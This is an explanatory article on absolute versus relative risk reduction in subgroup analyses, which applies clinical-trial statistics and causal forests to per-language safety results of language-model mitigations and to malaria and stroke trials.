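# Relative and Absolute Risk Reduction in Subgroup Evaluations of AI Safety Mitigations

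## What relative and absolute risk reduction measure

Absolute and relative risk reduction both measure how much an intervention lowers the rate of a bad outcome. The absolute risk reduction is the drop in percentage points, and the relative risk reduction is that drop as a share of the starting rate. Both measures come from medicine and apply unchanged to AI safety, where the intervention is a mitigation, such as safety fine-tuning or a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and the bad outcome is a harmful output from a language model. The choice between them matters most when an evaluator compares groups of users, such as speakers of different languages, whose rates of harmful output differed before the mitigation.

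### One filter, two groups

Suppose a model serves two groups of users, A and B. Without a filter, it produces harmful output on 40% of group A's test prompts and 4% of group B's. With the filter, the rates are 20% and 2%. The filter halved the rate of harmful output in both groups, but it prevented 20 harmful outputs per 100 prompts in group A and only 2 in group B.

The base rate, p0, is the share of a group's prompts that produce harmful output before the mitigation, and p1 is the share that do so with the mitigation in place. All the common effect measures are calculated from these two numbers.

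| Measure | Formula | Group A (40% to 20%) | Group B (4% to 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction (ARR) | p0 − p1 | 20 points | 2 points |
| Risk ratio (RR) | p1 / p0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relative risk reduction (RRR) | 1 − RR | 50% | 50% |
| Odds ratio (OR) | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] | 0.375 | 0.49 |
| Safe-response ratio | (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| Prompts treated per harmful output prevented | 1 / ARR | 5 | 50 |

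These are the standard clinical formulas under slightly different names. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) calls the last one the number needed to treat. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) calls the safe-response ratio the "survival ratio" and uses the risk difference, p1 − p0, which is the ARR with its sign flipped.

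The odds ratio needs the most care. Odds are the number of harmful outputs per safe output, so group A's odds fall from 40:60 (0.67) to 20:80 (0.25), which gives an odds ratio of 0.375. The odds ratio always equals the risk ratio divided by the safe-response ratio. When harmful output is rare, the safe-response ratio is close to 1 and the odds ratio nearly matches the risk ratio, as in group B. In group A, the risk ratio is 0.5, so someone who misread the odds ratio as a risk ratio would conclude that the filter removed 62.5% of harmful outputs, when it removed half.

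The safe-response ratio is the risk ratio for the opposite outcome. An evaluator can report either the attack success rate (the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers unsafely) or the share it handles safely. Colnet and colleagues quote the statistician Mindel Sheps, who asked in 1958 whether to "count the failures or the successes". The choice does not affect the size of the ARR and only inverts the odds ratio, but it can change what the risk ratios imply about the groups. With the invented filter, harmful outputs fell by half in both groups, while safe outputs rose by a third in group A and by 2% in group B.

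If A and B contribute equal numbers of prompts, the overall rate falls from 22% to 11%. The overall ARR is 11 points, the average of 20 and 2. But the overall number of prompts treated per harmful output prevented is about 9, not 27.5, the average of 5 and 50. An overall odds ratio can even fall outside the range of the subgroup odds ratios. Colnet and colleagues give a toy population in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 among women and about 0.17 among everyone else, but 0.26 in the two groups combined.

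### Why the effect cannot be equal on both scales

One identity links the two main scales:

ARR = p0 × RRR

Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, express the same relationship as a risk difference equal to (RR − 1) times the control-group risk.

If two groups have different base rates, a mitigation that has any effect cannot have both the same relative risk reduction and the same absolute risk reduction in each group, though both can differ. Let the base rates be a and b, both above zero. If the relative reduction is r in both groups, the absolute reductions are ra and rb, which differ by r(a − b). Since a and b are unequal, that difference is zero only if r is zero, which means that the mitigation does nothing. Conversely, if the absolute reduction is d in both groups, the relative reductions are d/a and d/b, which are equal only if d is zero.

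Both conditions are necessary. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, include them by requiring that both factors (here, the mitigation and group membership) affect the outcome. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, omit them, which makes the rule too strong. If groups A and B both go from 10% to 5%, for example, the effect is the same on every scale. VanderWeele and Knol also point out that finding a difference in effect between groups on *some* scale is unsurprising, because different base rates and a working treatment guarantee one.

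In the invented filter example, the risk ratios are equal but the ARRs differ, and real data can show the same pattern. In the stroke data that Colnet and colleagues use, blood-pressure drugs multiply the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 in both moderate-risk and mild-risk patients. The drugs prevent 80 strokes per 1,000 moderate-risk patients and 6 per 1,000 mild-risk patients, so doctors must treat 13 moderate-risk patients or 167 mild-risk patients to prevent one stroke.

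If the filter instead lowered group A's rate from 40% to 38%, and still lowered group B's from 4% to 2%, both rates would fall by 2 percentage points, but the risk ratios would be 0.95 and 0.50. The filter would remove a twentieth of group A's harmful outputs and half of group B's. An evaluator who reported only percentage points would see no subgroup difference here, and one who reported only ratios would have seen none with the original filter. This is called masking, where a difference that exists on one scale is absent on the scale the evaluator reports.

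The two scales can also rank the groups in opposite orders. If group A's rate falls from 40% to 24% and group B's falls from 4% to 2%, group A has the larger absolute reduction (16 points against 2), but group B has the larger relative reduction (50% against 40%). *On effect-measure modification*, a paper on how the measures move together, describes this reversal as more disconcerting than a difference between groups that appears on one scale and disappears on the other.

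Counting safe outputs instead of harmful ones can also reverse which group appears to benefit more. With the filter that takes group A from 40% to 38%, group B does far better by the risk ratio, but group A does slightly better by the safe-response ratio (1.03 against 1.02). Shannin and Brumback prove that when the ratios for the two opposite outcomes agree about which group has the stronger effect, the risk difference and the odds ratio agree as well. If all the risks are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the two ratios disagree one time in six. Harmful-output rates are not distributed this way, so the figure can't be used to predict how often reversals occur in safety evaluations, but it does suggest that they aren't limited to unusual cases.

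A reader needs the base rate to convert between relative and absolute risk reduction. If a developer reports only that a filter halved harmful output in every language, outsiders cannot work out how many harmful outputs it prevented in any of them. Medicine has long had the same problem. Shannin and Brumback cite a survey of 222 papers, 35% of which did not report the underlying risks anywhere. Under CONSORT (2025), the reporting checklist for randomised trials, researchers should report both absolute and relative effect sizes for binary outcomes.

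### Treatment, control and subgroups when the patient is a model

A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a treatment arm, which receives the drug, or a control arm, which does not. *Targeting relative risk heterogeneity with causal forests* (Shirvaikar, Storås and colleagues, 2023) describes this using potential outcomes. Each patient has one potential outcome with treatment and another without it, but investigators can observe only one of them, so a trial has to estimate p0 and p1 from different people.

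Testing a model is easier because the evaluator can run the same prompts with and without the mitigation. The run without it is the control, and a group's rate of harmful output in that run estimates the group's base rate. *SafeStart* (2026) tests a safety fix for mixture-of-experts models (models built from many subnetworks, of which only a few run at a time) and pairs prompts across conditions in this way. Its main test is McNemar's, which uses only the prompts whose label changed between the two conditions. Pairing can make the comparison more precise, but it doesn't change the formulas, since p0 and p1 are still two shares. It also doesn't reveal both potential outcomes perfectly, because a model that samples its answers may respond differently to the same prompt on a second run.

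*RAIL Guard* (2026) has a control arm of this kind for AI agents that call software tools. In 1,600 runs without a guardrail, the agents executed unsafe tool calls 10.6% of the time. The rate was 16.8% for one of the four models and between 8.0% and 9.6% for the other three. The subgroups here are models rather than users, but the arithmetic is the same. A guardrail that halved every model's rate would lower it by 8.4 percentage points for the worst model and 4.0 for the best.

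*Absolute vs. relative effects* (Andersen, 2021) defines subgroup analysis as checking whether an effect measure differs according to baseline characteristics, which are features fixed before treatment, such as language or dialect. Statisticians call such a difference effect heterogeneity. Testing for it requires comparing the groups with each other. Kent and colleagues warn against testing the treatment separately inside each subgroup, since the result in a small subgroup may fail to reach significance only because the subgroup is small. They recommend an interaction term, the regression coefficient that measures how much the effect differs between two groups on a given scale, such as absolute or relative.

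### Prognostic and predictive covariates

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) distinguishes between prognostic patient characteristics, which forecast the outcome, and predictive ones, which forecast who will respond more or less to the treatment. Some characteristics are both. For a safety mitigation, the equivalent of a patient characteristic is a covariate, meaning any recorded characteristic of a user or prompt. A prognostic covariate forecasts the base rate, and a predictive covariate forecasts how well the mitigation works.

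Without a control run, a difference in base rates is easy to confuse with a difference in the filter's effect. Suppose an evaluator tests only the filtered model and finds 20% harmful output in group A and 2% in group B. If the base rates were 40% and 4%, the filter halved both and left the ratio between the groups unchanged. If both base rates were 20%, the filter did nothing for group A and removed 90% of group B's harmful outputs. The evaluator needs the unfiltered run to distinguish these cases. Similarly, the Working Group says that studying only patients who received a therapy is generally not enough to distinguish prognostic from predictive markers.

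Even with a control run, whether a covariate is "predictive" depends on the scale used to measure the effect. With the original filter, group membership is prognostic and predicts the ARR but not the RRR. Shirvaikar and colleagues note that a cut from 40% to 10% is ten times as large on the difference scale as a cut from 4% to 1%, though both remove three-quarters of the risk. They worry that a search for differences in ARR will therefore "spuriously identify prognostic covariates" as sources of heterogeneity. These findings are spurious if the question is whether the treatment itself acts differently in different people, but someone who wants to know where a filter prevents the most harmful output would be looking for those covariates.

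### "Works equally well" on which scale?

The original filter reduced group A's rate of unsafe responses from 40% to 20%. For the filter to work equally well in group B, which starts at 4%, the rate would have to fall to 2% if the standard is an equal risk ratio, or to about 1.5% if it is an equal odds ratio. No filter could achieve an equal ARR or an equal safe-response ratio in group B, because the first would require an unsafe-response rate of minus 16% and the second would require safe answers to 128% of prompts.

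White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, work through a real case. A British trial tested whether ultrasound could spare infants with suspected hip dysplasia from treatment. Among infants under strong suspicion, ultrasound cut the share treated from 97% to 68%; among those under moderate suspicion, from 32% to 28%. The risk ratios, 0.71 and 0.86, did not differ significantly (P = 0.14). The risk differences, 28 points and 4 points, differed with P below 0.001, and so did the odds ratios. White and Elbourne explain that the tests disagree because they test different hypotheses. A common risk ratio would have taken the moderate group from 32% to 23%, and a common risk difference would have taken it to about 4%. The observed 28% is compatible with the former and nowhere near the latter. (A P value of 0.14 in a trial of 629 infants is thin evidence that the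 ratios really are equal, but it is all that the claim of "no subgroup difference" would have rested on.)

The claim that a treatment "works equally well in every group" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. Colnet and colleagues define an effect as homogeneous or heterogeneous with respect to both a set of covariates and a measure, so a claim of either kind should name both. Among 28 trials with a binary primary outcome in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Andersen found that 17 compared subgroups on a relative scale, nine on an absolute scale and one on both, while one did not state its scale. Andersen also reanalysed two large trials and found that risk ratios were roughly constant across levels of baseline risk in one, while risk differences came closer to constant in the other, so habit is a poor guide to which scale will be stable for a given treatment.

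Every measure in the table has the same point of no effect, p1 = p0. If a filter lowers harmful output in group A but leaves group B's unchanged or raises it, then, as White and Elbourne point out, changing the measure cannot remove the difference in effect between the groups.

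## One multilingual safety edit measured on four scales

Using the results in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026), we can repeat the comparison made with the invented filter for a real mitigation. Liang, Wang and Wang edited seven small language models from the Llama and Qwen families and counted how many of 313 harmful prompts drew an unsafe response in each of eight languages, before and after the edit. Llama-3.2-1B, the smaller of their two Llama models, is a good example because its base rates range from 2% in English to 57% in Bengali.

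### The edit and the judge

Models tend to be less safe in low-resource languages, for which developers have little text and few safety examples to train on. Liang and colleagues try to carry a model's English safety behaviour into other languages without retraining the model. They look for "safety neurons", units in the model's feed-forward layers that activate much more strongly on harmful queries than on harmless ones. They then calculate a small change to the weights feeding those neurons, so that a harmful query in Bengali, for example, produces activations closer to those for the same query in English. A penalty discourages changes that alter the model's activations on harmless queries. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes a single calculation.

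The test prompts come from the benchmark in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 313 forbidden questions that the major providers' latest models refused at the time. Liang and colleagues machine-translated the questions into seven other languages and used separate data to compute the edit. They also ran the unedited model on the same questions in every language as a control.

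A judge model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, labelled the responses. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model supports 119 languages and dialects and has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the judge labels the response unsafe. Users can treat controversial responses as either safe or unsafe, and that choice can change both p0 and p1.

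### Eight languages, two rankings

The table lists the languages from the lowest base rate to the highest.

| Language | Unsafe before (of 313) | Unsafe after | Base rate | ARR (points) | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 100% |
| Vietnamese | 31 | 4 | 9.9% | 8.6 | 87% |
| Chinese | 61 | 27 | 19.5% | 10.9 | 56% |
| Thai | 69 | 30 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 57% |
| Indonesian | 104 | 38 | 33.2% | 21.1 | 63% |
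| Hebrew | 109 | 115 | 34.8% | −1.9 | −6% |
| Japanese | 149 | 81 | 47.6% | 21.7 | 46% |
| Bengali | 179 | 144 | 57.2% | 11.2 | 20% |

The counts add up to 708 unsafe responses out of 2,504 before the edit (28.27%) and 439 out of 2,504 after it (17.53%). These percentages match the overall attack success rates that Liang and colleagues give for this model elsewhere in the paper.

Chinese and Bengali show masking on the absolute scale. The edit removed more than half of the unsafe responses in Chinese but only a fifth of those in Bengali. The ARRs hide this difference because the numbers of responses removed were almost the same, 34 in Chinese and 35 in Bengali. The gap between the two languages barely changed in percentage points (37.7 before the edit, 37.4 after), but the ratio nearly doubled. Bengali prompts were 2.9 times as likely as Chinese ones to draw an unsafe response before the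 edit, and 5.3 times as likely after it.

For Chinese and Indonesian, the relative scale masks the difference. The RRRs of 56% and 63% are fairly close, but the ARR was almost twice as large in Indonesian, at 21.1 points against 10.9. The edit prevented 66 unsafe responses in Indonesian and 34 in Chinese, mostly because Indonesian had more to prevent. An algorithm that looks for differences in ARR would therefore tend to group Indonesian with Bengali and separate it from Chinese, while one that looks for differences in the risk ratio would tend to group Indonesian with Chinese and separate it from Bengali.

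Japanese has the largest ARR of the eight languages, about two and a half times that of Vietnamese, but Vietnamese has nearly twice the RRR of Japanese. Vietnamese could not have matched the Japanese ARR of 21.7 points under any edit, because its base rate was only 9.9%. English has the second-lowest ARR in the table even though the edit removed every unsafe English response.

Hebrew got worse on every scale, but the increase was only six responses, which is small enough to be noise.

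### Chinese and Bengali on all four scales

Adding the odds ratio and the safe-response ratio splits the four measures two against two.

| Measure | Chinese (61 to 27) | Bengali (179 to 144) | Larger benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARR | 10.9 points | 11.2 points | Bengali, by one response |
| Risk ratio | 0.44 | 0.80 | Chinese |
| Odds ratio | 0.39 | 0.64 | Chinese |
| Safe-response ratio | 1.13 | 1.26 | Bengali |

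The ARRs in Chinese and Bengali are nearly equal, but the risk ratios differ widely, and which language benefited more depends on whether the ratio is based on harmful or safe outputs. The edit did much better in Chinese on harmful outputs but better in Bengali on safe ones, which rose by 26% (from 134 to 169), compared with 13% in Chinese (from 252 to 286).

The reversal occurs because the two relative measures have different denominators. The edit turned almost the same number of responses from unsafe to safe in each language. The relative fall in harmful outputs is that number divided by the harmful outputs the language started with, 61 in Chinese and 179 in Bengali. The relative rise in safe outputs is the same number divided by the safe outputs the language started with, 252 in Chinese and 134 in Bengali. Each language has 313 responses, so the one that starts with more harmful outputs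 starts with fewer safe ones. In symbols, the RRR is ARR / p0 and the relative rise in safe outputs is ARR / (1 − p0). If two groups have the same positive ARR, the group with the higher base rate therefore has the smaller RRR and the larger relative rise in safe outputs.

The ARRs do not have to be this close for the verdict to flip. To match the Chinese result, the edit would have had to make a different number of Bengali responses safe on each scale:

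- about 18 for an equal safe-response ratio
- 34 for an equal ARR
- about 72 for an equal odds ratio
- about 100 for an equal risk ratio

The actual number was 35. The two ratios would have conflicted at any number from 19 to 99, which covers most of the results the edit could plausibly have had in Bengali.

A developer or critic could accurately report either that safe responses rose about twice as much in Bengali as in Chinese, or that the edit removed nearly three times as large a share of harmful responses in Chinese as in Bengali. Colnet and colleagues cite two 1992 studies in which the scale used to report a treatment's effect influenced how likely physicians were to use it, so the choice of scale probably matters to readers of safety evaluations too.

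The medical statisticians Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) warn in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for systematic reviews, that switching the outcome being counted can substantially change a risk ratio, its statistical significance and its consistency across studies. Their rule of thumb is to count the less common outcome. That rule does not pick a single outcome here, because before the edit the less common outcome was harmful output in Chinese and safe output in Bengali.

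Mindel Sheps, who asked whether to count failures or successes, answered by recommending the ordinary risk ratio for interventions that lower the risk of a bad outcome and the survival ratio for those that raise it. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) explain her rule in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* Under this rule, an evaluator would count harmful outputs in both Chinese and Bengali and conclude that the edit worked better in Chinese. For Hebrew, where harmful output rose, the evaluator would use the safe-response ratio, which is 0.97.

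The odds ratio avoids the problem of which outcome to count, but it can also make unequal results look equal. The odds ratios for Chinese, Thai and Japanese are 0.39, 0.37 and 0.38. An evaluator who reported only these would see nearly the same effect in all three languages, although Japanese has twice the ARR of Chinese and an RRR ten percentage points lower.

### What the average leaves out

In their summary column, Liang and colleagues average the changes in the counts. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average is 33.625 fewer unsafe responses per language, or an ARR of 10.7 points. This figure is correct, and it almost exactly matches the reductions in both Chinese and Bengali, whose RRRs differ greatly. However, the average also cancels the decrease of six unsafe responses in English against the increase of six in Hebrew.

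That column has no base rates, so we can't calculate an RRR from it. With the full counts, the overall RRR is 38% if we pool all the responses and 53% if we average the eight languages' RRRs. Pooling gives more weight to languages with more harmful output, so Bengali gets a quarter of the weight and English less than 1%. The simple average weights every language equally, so the six unsafe responses in English count as much as the 179 in Bengali. I wouldn't trust either figure to describe what a typical user gets, because both ignore how many people use the model in each language.

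The column is also unreliable for comparing methods. Liang and colleagues compare their edit with MPO, a training method meant to carry English safety preferences into other languages. The eight-language table gives MPO's average on this model as 23.15 fewer unsafe responses, the same figure as in the paper's six-language table. Averaging all eight languages gives 27.4, which reduces the edit's lead over MPO from about ten responses per language to about six.

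*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, summarizes the paper as showing that the edit reduces attack success rates in low-resource languages, but gives no figures by language. Readers of the review therefore cannot tell that the edit removed only a fifth of unsafe responses in Bengali, or that unsafe responses in Hebrew increased in both Llama models.

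### The other six models

Most of the other models show the same pattern. The table gives the range of base rates in each model and the results for Bengali, with its rank among the eight languages in brackets.

| Model | Base rates | Bengali ARR (points) | Bengali RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% to 57% | 11.2 (4th) | 20% (7th) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% to 35% | 14.4 (joint 1st) | 41% (6th) |
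| Qwen2-0.5B | 48% to 72% | 11.2 (6th) | 17% (6th) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 6% to 60% | 11.8 (5th) | 20% (8th) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10% to 58% | 9.6 (6th) | 16% (8th) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18% to 50% | 14.4 (joint 6th) | 29% (8th) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% to 31% | 12.1 (1st) | 39% (8th) |

Bengali had the highest base rate in every model except Qwen2-0.5B, and in those six models it ranked higher on ARR than on RRR. The clearest case was Qwen2.5-7B, where Bengali had the largest ARR of any language and the smallest RRR. Chinese showed the reverse pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the largest RRR (83%) and the smallest ARR (8.0 points).

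In two of the models, Bengali had the same ARR as another language. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edit removed 45 unsafe responses each in Japanese and Bengali, but the RRR was 57% in Japanese and 41% in Bengali. In Qwen2.5-3B, it removed 45 each in Indonesian and Bengali, but the RRR was 75% in Indonesian and 29% in Bengali.

Qwen2-0.5B is the exception because it was unsafe in every language. Its highest base rate is only 1.5 times its lowest, so dividing by the base rate hardly changes the order of the languages. Chinese comes first and Hebrew last on both scales.

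Bengali's high base rate probably doesn't fully explain its low RRRs. In Llama-3.2-1B, Japanese had a base rate only ten points lower but more than twice the RRR. Liang and colleagues found that low-resource languages share fewer safety neurons with English, which could make an edit aimed at English activation patterns less effective in them. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found that the internal features that track safety in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are entangled with those that identify the language. Interfering with safety features could also change the language of the response. They did not study Bengali or Hebrew, so this entanglement is only a possible explanation for the results in those languages.

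The choice of scale also affects comparisons between models. Liang and colleagues write that the safety gains are particularly pronounced in smaller models such as Qwen2-0.5B, where they point to "substantial absolute reductions", and more moderate in larger or better-aligned ones. This is right in percentage points for the smallest and largest Qwen models. Across all eight languages, the edit lowered the rate of unsafe responses by 13.2 points in Qwen2-0.5B and 6.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The relative reduction, however, was greater in the larger model, where the edit removed 56% of unsafe responses, compared with 22% in the smaller one.

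## How a causal forest looks for subgroups, and where base rates enter

An evaluator can compare eight languages by hand, but an evaluation may also record each prompt's topic, length and jailbreak technique, and the groups that matter may be combinations that nobody thought to compare. A causal forest automates the search with an ensemble of decision trees that split the data where the estimated treatment effect differs most. *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) describes the version in the software package grf, which Shirvaikar and colleagues call the current state of the art. The forest measures the treatment effect as a difference in rates, so base rates affect its results.

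### What the forest estimates

Let W be 1 for a prompt run with the mitigation and 0 for one run without it, let Y be 1 if the output is harmful, and let X stand for the recorded covariates. A prompt's potential outcomes are then Y(1) with the mitigation and Y(0) without it. The forest estimates the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average difference between them among prompts with the same covariates:

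τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = p1(x) − p0(x)

This is the ARR for that kind of prompt, with its sign flipped.

Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter (2018), in *Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, list four assumptions behind such estimates:

- Among prompts with the same covariates, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes.
- Every kind of prompt has some chance of landing in either arm.
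- The treatment does not change the covariates.
- Treating one prompt does not affect the outcome of another.

An evaluator who runs every prompt in both arms satisfies the first two by design. The third rules out covariates such as the length of the model's answer, which a filter can change. The fourth should hold if every prompt starts a new conversation.

### How a tree chooses a split

An ordinary decision tree splits data where the outcome differs most. Given results from the invented filter, it would separate groups A and B simply because A produces more harmful output. A causal tree compares effects instead. It starts with all the data in one node and considers every way of cutting that node in two on a single covariate, such as Bengali or not, or longer than 50 words or not. For each cut, it estimates the effect in the two child nodes and calculates a score:

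Δ = (n1 × n2 / n²) × (τ̂1 − τ̂2)²

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of observations in the children, n is the number in the parent, and τ̂1 and τ̂2 are the estimated effects. The algorithm makes the cut with the highest score, then repeats the search inside each child. Athey and colleagues use this score because, as they show, a high score approximately corresponds to a low expected squared error in the effect estimates.

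The size term protects against cutting off tiny groups whose effects look extreme by chance. It equals 0.25 for an even cut and 0.09 for a cut of 10% against 90%, so the uneven cut needs an effect difference about 1.7 times as large to get the same score. The theory also requires each child node to receive at least a fixed share of its parent's observations.

Re-estimating the effects for every possible split would be slow, so the software estimates the effect once in the parent node and gives each observation a number for how far it pulls that estimate up or down. A standard regression tree then uses those numbers to choose the split. Athey and colleagues prove that this shortcut approximates the exact score for each split closely enough for their purposes.

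### Honesty, subsampling and weights

A tree that tries hundreds of splits will find some that look good by chance. If it used the same observations to estimate the effects, it would exaggerate the differences, because it chose the splits that made them large. An "honest" tree avoids this by randomly dividing its data into two halves, one for choosing the splits and the other for estimating the effects. Each tree then has only half as much data for either job, although a prompt that helps choose splits in one tree can help estimate effects in another.

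A single tree is also unstable, because changing a few labels can change the first split and every split below it. A causal forest reduces this instability by combining many trees (2,000 in the simulations by Athey and colleagues). Each tree is grown on a random subsample of the data, and each split is chosen from a random selection of covariates. The variation between batches of trees grown on different halves of the data also provides confidence intervals.

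To estimate the effect for a prompt with covariates x, the forest does not average the trees' separate answers. It gives each observation i a weight for how often it shares a leaf (a final node) with x:

α_i(x) = (1/B) × Σ_b 1[i is in x's leaf in tree b] / (number of observations in that leaf)

B is the number of trees. If a leaf has 50 prompts, for example, that tree gives each of them a weight of 1/50 and gives prompts outside the leaf a weight of zero. Without centering, the estimated effect is the weighted rate of harmful output with the mitigation minus the weighted rate without it. The weights protect against a bias that averaging would not remove. For many quantities, estimates from small leaves are systematically off, so their average is too.

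### Centering, and why it leaves base rates in

Before growing the forest, the software can center both the outcome and the treatment on their predicted values:

Ỹ = Y − m̂(X) and W̃ = W − ê(X)

Here m̂(X) is the predicted rate of harmful output for that kind of prompt, regardless of treatment arm, and ê(X) is its predicted chance of treatment. The software makes the predictions for each observation without using that observation.

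Centering protects against confounding. Suppose an analyst uses logs from a product that applied its filter mostly to Bengali prompts, which had a high base rate. In any node that mixed Bengali and English prompts, the filter would look worse than it was, because the filtered prompts were riskier. In a simulation with confounding and no true effect, centering cut the mean squared error of Athey and colleagues' forest by about three-quarters, from 0.112 to 0.027. In a simulation with varying effects but no confounding, the error was almost the same with centering (0.087) as without it (0.085). Knaus and colleagues compared eleven estimators in 24 simulated settings based on real data, and the centered causal forest was one of four that performed relatively well in all of them.

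Confounding is not a concern when an evaluator runs every prompt in both arms. For randomized trials, *What Makes Forest-Based Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators Work?* (2022) recommends centering the outcome and using the known probability of treatment, which here would be one half.

Since m̂(X) is a prediction of risk, subtracting it might seem to take base rates out of the analysis. It doesn't, because the same number comes off both arms. With equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered prompts, the invented filter gives:

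| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without the filter | 40% | 4% |
| Rate with the filter | 20% | 2% |
| Predicted rate, ignoring the arm | 30% | 3% |
| Centered rate without the filter | +10 points | +1 point |
| Centered rate with the filter | −10 points | −1 point |
| Effect after centering | −20 points | −2 points |

Centering removes the difference in average risk between the groups (30% versus 3%), but the effect is still ten times as large in group A as in group B. The score for separating the two groups is 0.25 × 0.18², or 0.0081, with or without centering.

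The same thing happens with any mitigation that has a constant risk ratio. If the ratio is 0.5 everywhere, the ARR for any kind of prompt is half its base rate. Anything that predicts the base rate, such as language, topic or jailbreak technique, therefore also predicts the ARR, and the forest will split on it given enough data. Honesty and subsampling don't prevent these splits, because they guard against chance differences and the differences in ARR are real.

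Squaring the difference also makes it harder to notice failures in groups with low base rates. Take two equally large groups with base rates of 4%, and suppose the filter removes all harmful output in one and none in the other. The squared difference in effect is 0.0016. If the base rates are instead 40% and 20% and the filter halves both, the squared difference is 0.01. The second split scores about six times as high, even though the filter has the same relative effect in both of its groups and fails completely in one group of the first split.

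### Severe malaria in African children

*Artesunate versus quinine in the treatment of severe falciparum malaria* (Dondorp, Fanello and colleagues, 2010) reports the AQUAMAT trial, which randomly assigned 5,425 children in nine African countries to artesunate or to quinine, the established drug. Mortality was 10.9% in the quinine arm and 8.5% in the artesunate arm, a relative reduction of 22.5%.

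The children's predicted risk of death ranged from under 1% to over 80%, according to Shirvaikar and colleagues. If artesunate prevented 22.5% of deaths at every level of risk, it would save about 0.2 lives per 100 children at 1% risk and 18 per 100 at 80% risk. A causal forest would then split on variables that predict death, even though the relative reduction in risk was the same for every child.

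Two of the trial's subgroup comparisons show how this could play out. The ARRs and RRRs below come from the published counts of deaths.

| Subgroup | Died on quinine | Died on artesunate | ARR (points) | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coma | 96 of 1,764 (5.4%) | 70 of 1,832 (3.8%) | 1.6 | 30% |
| Coma | 199 of 945 (21.1%) | 160 of 880 (18.2%) | 2.9 | 14% |
| No severe acidosis | 52 of 1,314 (4.0%) | 49 of 1,275 (3.8%) | 0.1 | 3% |
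| Severe acidosis | 189 of 975 (19.4%) | 149 of 1,009 (14.8%) | 4.6 | 24% |

Children in a coma had a larger absolute benefit but a smaller relative one, though both differences are small enough to be noise. A causal forest would be more likely to split on acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. The ARRs there differ by 4.5 points, with a z statistic of about 2.4 (the difference divided by its standard error, where values beyond about 2 are conventionally significant). Dondorp and colleagues found no significant difference in the odds ratios (P = 0.25). Much of the gap in ARR could come from the base rates, since a uniform 22.5% relative reduction would have produced a gap of 3.5 points.

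Watson and Holmes (2020), in *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes*, reanalysed the trial without a causal forest. They used data from over 4,000 other patients to build a model that predicts death from coma and base deficit, a measure of acidosis, and then ranked the AQUAMAT patients by predicted risk. The absolute benefit of artesunate rose steeply with risk. Watson and Holmes conclude that the drug's superiority comes from a very large effect in the most severely ill patients. This is correct if the effect is measured in percentage points, but a constant relative reduction would also produce a rising curve, so the curve is not evidence that artesunate acts differently in sicker children.

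The same ambiguity affects *Machine learning analysis plans for randomised controlled trials* (Watson and Holmes, 2020), which searched for subgroups in AQUAMAT's sister trial in Asia. It used an ordinary random forest to predict each patient's risk of death under each drug. The predicted absolute benefit varied with the number of parasites and with base deficit, both of which also predict death. The parasite result has a plausible biological explanation, since artesunate kills young parasites that quinine misses. But a difference in absolute benefit can't separate that mechanism from the effect of a higher base rate of death among patients with many parasites.

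### Chinese, Bengali and Indonesian as candidate splits

Liang and colleagues' weight edit to Llama-3.2-1B removed 34 unsafe responses in Chinese, 35 in Bengali and 66 in Indonesian, out of 313 prompts in each language. If a node contains only Chinese and one of the other two languages, the two groups are equally large, so the size term is 0.25 for either pairing.

| Candidate split | Difference in ARR | Squared difference | Score | z |
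|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Bengali | 0.3 points (1 response) | 0.000010 | 0.0000026 | 0.07 |
| Chinese and Indonesian | 10.2 points (32 responses) | 0.010 | 0.0026 | 2.4 |

The difference in responses between Chinese and Indonesian is 32 times as large as that between Chinese and Bengali, so the squared difference is 1,024 (32²) times as large. The forest would therefore favour the split between Chinese and Indonesian, where the RRRs are fairly close (56% and 63%), over the one between Chinese and Bengali, where they are far apart (56% and 20%).

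Most of the gap between Chinese and Indonesian comes from their base rates. If the edit had removed the same share of unsafe responses in Indonesian as in Chinese, it would have removed 58, which accounts for 24 of the 32 responses in the gap. In Bengali, the same share would have been about 100 responses, 66 more than in Chinese. But the edit's relative effect was weaker in Bengali, which cancelled 65 of those 66 and left almost no gap for a difference-based rule to detect.

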